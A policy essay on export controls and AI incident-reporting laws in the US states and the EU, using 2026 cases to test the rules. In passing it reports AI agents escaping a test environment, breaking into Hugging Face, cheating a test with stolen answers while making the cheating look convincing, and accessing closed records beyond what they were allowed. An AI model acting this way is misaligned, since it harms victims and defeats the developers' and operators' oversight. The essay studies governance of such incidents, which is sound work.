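|---|---|
| Weights of closed models | No entry of their own on the control list; Commerce may still try to restrict a named model by letter |
| Advanced AI chips, with related software and technology | Controlled |
| Remote use of those chips | Exporters and data centers need a license if the center will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo |
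| Use of a model over the internet | No general license requirement; Commerce claimed the power to impose one in June 2026 |
| Technical assistance | Controlled if it supports foreign military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, among other uses, or counts as a defense service |

Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. This is bad for security but helps accident investigators, since a foreign institute can rerun an open model without asking anyone. To rerun a closed model, the institute needs the developer's cooperation, and in June the developer needed the government's cooperation as well.

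### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used such letters for chip sales to China but had never written one as broad as the letter to Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's account. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it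 switched both models off for everyone.

Whether or not the concern was justified, the government's response to a suspected safety failure shut out many of the people who could investigate it. Anthropic's foreign engineers could not work with the model they were supposed to repair. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute could no longer repeat those tests. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it.

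Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence needed in a crisis. Officials could answer that they had to act before they knew how serious the flaw was, and that any exception for foreign institutions might have given an adversary access. That argument is reasonable for the first few days, but it doesn't justify excluding a British institute that already knew the models.

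On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees, along with selected partners and their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, the German broadcaster DW reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that exports of the models, including deemed exports, no longer need a license, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

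The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests the department lacked this power. Harvard Law Review adds that someone who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The EAR also do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer might reconstruct its source code. That weakens the case Commerce could argue, that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers.

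The same essay discusses a theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that would be more troublesome for incident reports. Under this theory, an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. An agent's log consists largely of the model's answers, so if the agent had been working on chip design or a weapon, exporting parts of the log could require a license whether or not the model itself is controlled.

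Lutnick's statement cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, rather than a lack of authority, so Commerce could send a similar letter after the next incident. Developers may also become more cautious even without a letter. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarizes a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model in September without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable US organizations had access. Anthropic did not explain why. OpenAI had given the institute GPT-6 Astra to test days earlier, so the omission may have been one company's decision.

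### Who could read the report?

Suppose the developer in the test case wants to share what it has learned with its foreign engineers, the UK AI Security Institute, and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The command has removed everything classified, and no Commerce letter is in force. Whether export controls allow this depends on what the report contains.

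| Content | Foreign engineers | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain account of what the agent did and how the staff stopped it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of a rerun with invented parts records | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Closed model's weights | Probably, after a check of the end-use rules | Probably, after the same check | Probably, after the same check |
| Details of the software flaw | Yes, if they are working on the repair | Usually, and clearly if it is coordinating the repair | Usually, and clearly if it is coordinating the repair |
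| Technical data about the aircraft | Only with State Department authorization | Only with authorization or under an exemption | Only with authorization |

The first two rows cover most of what another developer or regulator needs. Export law is therefore a smaller barrier to sharing AI incident reports than people might assume, at least until Commerce sends a letter. A company that refuses to share a plain account "for export control reasons" should have to say which part of the account is controlled.

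The aircraft maintenance data are subject to ITAR, but neither the UK institute nor the AI Office needs them. Since 2024, an ITAR exemption has let approved organizations in Britain, Australia and the United States exchange much military technology without individual licenses. To receive the data under this exemption, the UK institute would have to be an approved user, and the technology must not be on a list of exclusions. The AI Office has no such exemption, and its staff come from many countries, so a license would have to cover all their nationalities.

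Model weights are harder to deal with. They are no longer on the control list, but after what happened in June, a cautious lawyer might still ask Commerce for a written answer before sending them abroad. An investigator can often avoid the question by testing the model on the developer's computers, but only as long as the law allows the developer to give a foreign institute access.

### What a safety exception for AI would need to say

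Safety and performance are almost the same thing for a rocket, which is why Loral's committee got into trouble. They are easier to separate in AI. A foreign developer could not make its model much more capable by learning that an agent bypassed a restriction when it ran out of data, and that a monitor took six hours to detect this. But a detailed account of how hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face might help an attacker. An exception to export controls should therefore freely cover information about what failed and how long detection took, but cover details of attack methods with more care.

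The core of the text could be a single sentence allowing a developer, without a license, to give a listed recipient the information needed to understand, contain or prevent a control incident. The rest of the text would have to settle six points.

1. *Events.* It should cover near misses as well as control incidents, since a warning is most useful before anyone suffers harm.
2. *Information.* The sequence of events, the instructions, relevant parts of the log, the cause and the fix should qualify. Weights, full training code and chip technology should not, and a working exploit should go only to those repairing the flaw.
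3. *Recipients.* The list should include the developer's own investigators, the owners of affected systems and named foreign bodies. The AI Office needs a mention by name because some existing exceptions cover the agencies of national governments, and it belongs to the EU. The text should also treat each body as one recipient, whatever passports its staff hold.
4. *Timing.* A developer should be able to send an urgent warning at once and notify Commerce the same day. It could send a fuller analysis after, say, five working days unless Commerce objected in writing.
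5. *Use.* Recipients should promise to use the information only for safety and not to pass it on without permission.
6. *Later restrictions.* If Commerce restricts a model by letter, the channel should stay open unless the letter expressly closes it and gives a reason that the listed bodies may see.

Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule included a similar exception, which let developers send controlled weights to companies headquartered in allied and partner countries, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. A safety exception would cover much less sensitive material, but it would also have to include government bodies.

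Companies might abuse the exception by labeling ordinary technology transfers as safety work. The notices to Commerce would leave a record that officials could check. For the most sensitive investigations, Commerce could also require monitors like those in the 1998 satellite law. A dishonest company would still have to hide the transfer from the government, as it must now.

Commerce could adopt such an exception for items under the EAR, but the State Department would have to write its own for military data. Neither could release classified records. In the test case, the developer could use the exception to give the British institute and the AI Office its training findings and rerun results, even if a letter about the model arrived the following day. The institute could then test whether other developers' agents also break into closed records when they run short of data.

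## What AI incident laws require and how they protect secrets

An export exception would let a developer send a safety report abroad but would not require the developer to write one, and US federal law seldom does either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no general federal law requires companies to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some ordinary business laws may apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, so the first rule may soon cover it. But if an agent alarms its developer in a test without leaking data or worrying investors, the developer may not have to disclose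 the incident.

Three states and the European Union have gone further.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that built an equally capable model with less computing would not have to report incidents involving that model.

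The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The information on New York's penalties comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
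|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office for digital governance | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
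| First yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

New York opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth, a model's deception of its developer, needs no victim but must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bar for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. In that event, the model must have

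- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves large gaps. For example, if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights but hurt nobody, the theft would not be reportable.

The states' forms require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. This information helps answer only the first of a reader's questions, whether the event happened as stated. The developer does not have to explain the cause, describe a fix or hand over a log. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

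California and Illinois also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Their fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under these laws for failing to do so.

### How the states keep reports secret

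All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. New York extends the exemption to copies it passes to other government bodies. State exemptions don't bind federal agencies, so if California sent a report to a federal agency, the developer would depend on Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act to keep it private.

In California and Illinois, officials may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's officials may consider the same risks when deciding whether to share a report, but they don't have to. None of these provisions covers sending reports to other developers, and none of the laws requires a developer to notify an organization harmed by its model.

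Large developers must also send each state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York may share these summaries with other governments, but the sharing provisions in California and Illinois do not mention them. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security.

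The redaction rules in California and Illinois apply to documents that developers publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer may cut whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and its reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. That description resembles a redaction statement, except that the developer is describing its own redactions. The retention rule does not cover logs, so a developer could report a critical safety incident on time and then delete the evidence without breaking the rule.

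The public will see only yearly summaries of anonymized, pooled information that leave out anything that could compromise a trade secret or national security. There are so few frontier developers that describing even one incident might identify the company. California's first summary may report no incidents, since no breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Readers could not tell whether the year had been safe or the definition was too narrow. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not its definition of a critical safety incident.

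Illinois does better on verification. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year who has no financial ties to them beyond the audit fee. The auditor may see unredacted material, though the developer can forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to creating a trade-secret equivalent of an auditor with a security clearance. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, not whether a particular incident report is accurate. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit.

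The laws also accommodate federal secrecy. All three exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a confidentiality clause in a defense contract could remove the duty to report to California.

### What Europe requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They must track and document serious incidents, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to

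- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much broader than the American one, because one death or one badly damaged factory is enough. But like most of the American categories, it requires harm.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies the details that Article 55 lacks. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It sets these limits for a first report:

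| Event | Days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must cover the chain of events, the root cause, any safeguards that failed and what the company has done in response. The company must also keep its records for at least five years. The report covers all the questions that California's short form leaves open, although the company still answers them itself.

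Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. Their providers must report incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, a provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the cause. This ban would help any investigator who needs the exact system that ran, and American AI law has nothing like it. But the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will have little to apply to before then.

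Under Article 78, the officials who receive this information may request only what is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They must protect trade secrets and source code, but they can still exchange information with one another and issue warnings. They can also share secrets with regulators in countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office may learn of dangers that American officials have not heard about.

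The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not cover the agent on the command's network in the test case. The underlying model would still be subject to Article 55 if the developer also sold it in Europe, but the Act does not clearly settle whether a failure in an excluded system counts as an incident of the model. Even if it does count, the developer would probably be unable to report a classified event to EU regulators.

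### Washington's requests

The federal government took several steps in the autumn of 2026, but none created a binding duty to report. On 29 September, President Trump released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

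A week and a half later, Anthropic's visa applications became public. Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they did not name a law that a slow developer would break.

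The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", among other subjects. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. In November the task force added an incentive to its demand by advising agencies to ease liability for companies that report.

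The task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research at the Defense Department, to design a reporting process meant to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. His department has the cleared staff and secure networks that sensitive reports require. It also buys the developers' models, and this year it dropped Anthropic. AI developers may be as reluctant to report incidents to a customer that can drop them as pilots were to report theirs to the FAA.

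The most detailed federal document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which appeared the day after the meeting. Its ten voluntary practices run from preparing controls to sharing information publicly. Hoefer picks out what they ask of a developer after an incident:

1. preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did;
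2. keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed;
3. find the root cause;
4. write an after-action report; and
5. strengthen the controls before restarting the system.

The agencies also offer channels for reporting control incidents and near misses. OpenAI's escapes in late May would be hard to leave out of such a system, whether they were called incidents or near misses.

The practices come closer than any US statute to describing what makes a report credible, but they are voluntary. They are written mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, and "may also apply" to those that only use agents, such as the command in the test case. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices concerns coordination with affected parties, but a victim whom the developer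 ignores cannot enforce it.

State law could make such guidance binding on some companies. All three states let officials accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules, if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates state law. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The October practices might not qualify in their current form, but a later version could.

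A later version is likely, because NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updated incident response guidelines, evidence collection and information sharing as areas for future work.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

GovAI notes that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold. Since nobody was hurt, only the fourth category, deception of the developer, could plausibly have applied. Arnold and Llerena examined the elements of that category in July, when little was known about the break-in.

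*Did the models deceive OpenAI to subvert its controls?* They got around their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena noted that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had hidden their actions. METR later found that the agents aimed to make their cheating convincing, which strengthened the case for deception.

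*Did it happen outside a test designed to provoke this behavior?* Arguably it did, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment, not whether they would attack a real company.

The hardest element to satisfy is that the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The damage was small, and Arnold and Llerena considered the event far from mass injury or $1 billion in losses. But the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and hundreds of agents had carried one out, so a reasonable official could decide either way.

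The definition is a problem because a developer must already understand an incident quite well to know whether to report it. If California's 15-day reporting period had started in July, it would have ended weeks before the investigation that produced the evidence on deception was finished. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting exists to produce such information and should not depend on having it first.

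In Europe, the dispute is over whether the break-in did the kind of harm that makes an incident serious under the Act. Fischer and Presta say it arguably did not, because it caused no death, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance does not bind courts. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, supports reporting because it expressly lists cyberattacks.

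OpenAI notified the AI Office, though whether it had to is disputed. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. None of the American laws would have led to an investigation like this. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services a short form to review, but no power of its own to demand the prompts, logs and internal warnings behind it.

The investigation will test powers that the AI Office gained on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. The attack took place in July, when the duty to report already applied but the AI Office could not yet issue fines, so OpenAI's later answers may expose it to more risk than its first notice.

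The other events of 2026 fit the legal definitions less closely. Of the assessments in the table, only California's on Hugging Face is an official ruling.

| Event | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes from OpenAI's test environment, May | Probably not; no injury, and higher catastrophic risk is hard to show | Probably not; no harm |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | California said no | Disputed; OpenAI reported it |
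| Medicare portal, June | Probably not; no injury | Doubtful under the Act, arguable under the code of practice |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | No | Probably not |
| Visa applications, May and August | No | Probably not |
| The test case | No; no injury, and the agent subverted the command's controls, not the developer's | No, for the agent itself |

Developers disclosed most of these events anyway, because they wanted to appear candid, a victim had noticed, or officials were about to find out. In another case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

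### Three delays

When people complain that a company took months to report an incident, they may mean that it was slow to detect the event, to tell those affected, or to tell the public. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases both took about 12 weeks or a little less from the event to the notice, but for different reasons.

| Delay | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to detection | About seven or eight weeks | About two months |
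| From detection to telling those affected | About a month | Up to two weeks |
| From telling them to telling the public | About two weeks | A few days |

Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about a month before it told the Australian government by emailing a general public inbox. The company has since apologized. Anthropic acted faster once it knew about the false tip, but the police had held the tip for more than two months without knowing that a machine had written it.

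Legal reporting deadlines limit only the delay after detection. If OpenAI had notified Services Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the total delay would have fallen from 84 days to about 56. The same rule would have saved perhaps about a week in Philadelphia. The state laws would not have required such notice in either case, because neither event seems to qualify and the reports go to state officials instead of the victims.

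A deadline that starts at discovery can also reward a company for not looking for incidents. New York and Illinois partly prevent this, because a developer there can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened. But no state requires developers to search their logs within a set time.

Better detection could save more time than a shorter reporting deadline. Suppose a developer checks a fresh random tenth of its stored agent logs each week, and one log shows an agent breaking into a website. On average, the developer will need ten weeks to find that log. Checking a fifth of the logs each week would save five weeks. Cutting the deadline from California's 15 days to New York's 72 hours would save 12 days.

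The delay in telling the public is the easiest to defend. Keeping a software flaw quiet protects users until it is repaired, and a victim may need time to check its own systems. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not telling the victim. The victim needs to know only which system the agent entered, when, and what it did there, and these details don't reveal how the developer built its model.

### Proposals for better laws

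GovAI makes seven recommendations for state and EU reporting rules. Each addresses a real gap, and each has a cost.

| Recommendation | The gap | The main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The escapes in late May were probably not reportable | Agencies may drown in minor reports |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Developers run their most capable models in-house first | Reports would describe unreleased products |
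| Require independent investigation of serious events | Companies now set the terms | Few people have the skills, and the work is slow |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face published on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its agents | Traces may expose harmless users, and criminals may remove them |
| Specify which data developers must keep | No state requires them to keep the logs | Storage costs money and attracts thieves |
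| Try out a safe harbor | Candid reports can help plaintiffs | It may protect negligent companies |
| Require plans for fixes, check them and share the lessons | State forms do not ask about a fix | Rivals could learn trade secrets |

Arnold and Llerena agree on near misses and unreleased models. They would also let regulators change by rule what companies must report, since an event that is alarming this year may be routine and well understood by next year. And they want officials to be able to investigate, because no form can cover every question.

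They answer the objection about cost by matching the breadth of a duty to its burden. A law that requires only a date and a paragraph can cover many kinds of events, while a demand for logs and interviews should be limited to a few serious ones. During an emergency, a company could file a bare notice and explain later. Less urgent findings could go into regular reports, with companies allowed to pool and anonymize them. This seems right, but the current state laws do the opposite, requiring a report that would take an hour to write and only for a very narrow set of events.

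Over-reporting is a more serious worry, but it is easy to exaggerate. Suppose six developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 produces a near miss. That makes 60 reports a day, or about 1,800 a month. NASA's aviation reporting system receives more than 10,000 a month. An agency could handle the volume if it sorted reports as NASA does and pursued only a few, but it would struggle if each report contained a 500,000-token log.

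Current laws treat the risk of leaks as the most serious objection to reporting. The objection grows stronger as reports improve, because detailed accounts of every developer's failures would attract foreign spies as well as plaintiffs and prosecutors. Part of the solution is to separate the duty to keep evidence from the duty to hand it over. A developer could preserve the full log, file a cryptographic commitment to it with the state and submit a short account. Officials would open the log only in an investigation, so they would have little to leak, but the developer would have to keep its copy safe for years.

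Sharing lessons across borders requires agencies in both countries. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Reporting when a safety claim fails

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a different definition of an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer should write a "national security case", which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot meaningfully help someone without hacking expertise to attack critical infrastructure. Any event that weakens a claim in the case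 would then count as an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and relevant documents to find the cause, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega defends the approach by comparing it with other dangerous industries. In 2024 a nuclear utility notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was imminent. The rules listed the failed safeguard, so the utility did not have to estimate the chance of a disaster. An AI developer's claims could serve the same purpose as those rules. If OpenAI had claimed that models under test could not leave their closed environment, the first escape in May would have disproved the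 claim, and nobody would have had to debate deception or catastrophic risk.

As written, the plan would have missed those escapes, because it covers only models that the public can use. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. He also admits a more basic weakness, which is that developers can reduce the number of incidents they have to report by making fewer claims. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Requiring that review would make the plan harder to pass, because it comes close to the licensing that the administration's June order declined to authorize.

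Broad claims bring back some of the vagueness the plan was meant to remove. Almost any successful misuse of a model slightly weakens the claim that it poses no unacceptable risk, and Ortega does not say how strong the evidence must be. A better list would contain specific claims about behavior that a log can disprove, such as "the agent does not open records that its operator has closed to it".

Such claims also help when the evidence is secret, because a developer could publish them in advance and later announce that one no longer holds without releasing the log that disproved it. In the test case, a notice that the claim about closed records had failed would reveal nothing about aircraft parts, the network or the developer's training methods. The civilian agency running the same model could restrict its own agent that day. But Ortega's duty falls on developers, and only the command knows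 that the claim has failed. Congress would have to require government operators to tell the developer, or an agency such as CAISI, when a model on a classified network breaks one of its published claims.
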